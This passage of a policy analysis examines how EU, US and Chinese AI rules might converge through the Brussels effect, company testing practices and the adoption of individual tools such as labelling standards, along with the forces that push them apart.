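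The EU joined Pax Silica that June, along with Germany and the Netherlands, which complicates Liang's hopes for cooperation with Europe. Standards for autonomous driving are probably the easier place to start. The UN already has a regulation on automated driving systems, and I-AIIG lists a session on implementing it among its 2026 events. Healthcare looks harder, because medical AI often depends on patient data, and both European and Chinese law restrict sending it abroad. Complementary industries may give the two sides a reason to negotiate without making their rules compatible.

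### How national rules might converge

Countries can also move towards similar laws without a common forum. Liang does not explain how the three systems might bring this about. His call for shared practice comes closest to an explanation. The arguments that follow are not his.

The AI Act could spread through the Brussels effect, a term the law professor Anu Bradford coined in 2012. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several, and foreign governments may copy the rules into their own laws. Some evidence supports both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. South Korea and Vietnam have since brought in broad AI laws that, like the AI Act, place stricter duties on riskier uses, though the resemblance alone does not prove they copied it.

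The evidence against a strong effect is at least as good. Meta refused to sign the code, and companies have held back some AI features from Europe, which shows that they can treat it as a separate market when its rules are costly. A senior Chinese legislator was reluctant to adopt the EU's risk-based approach, and Trump opposes global rules. The EU also weakened its own example in 2026 when it postponed the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, so foreign companies have no immediate need to meet them and foreign legislators cannot yet see how they work.

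The Brussels effect is likely to be stronger for AI models than for the products that use them. A developer usually trains a large model once and sells access to it in many countries, so testing it for the EU also benefits users elsewhere. A company that sells hiring software can more easily offer a different version in each market.

US policy could lead to convergence through the practices companies adopt. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Five leading developers also have testing agreements with a federal standards centre. Because American models are used worldwide, these companies' practices can spread without a treaty, but a company can drop them when they become inconvenient.

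Market power can also drive countries away. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Some firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. If that continues, American practice will reach fewer of the world's users.

Other governments could adopt individual tools from China's rules, such as the algorithm registry, labels for AI-generated content or limits on AI companions, without passing a general AI law or accepting Chinese political censorship. This approach fits Liang's call to share practice, and it may suit countries with small regulatory agencies. So far, though, there is little evidence that governments have copied Chinese tools directly, and similar labelling duties elsewhere could be a response to the same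 problem.

Countries that copy regulatory tools one at a time can also end up with incompatible technical standards. China's labelling standard specifies its own hidden data field for AI-generated files, while many Western companies use C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Two countries could therefore both require labels but have software that cannot read each other's labels.
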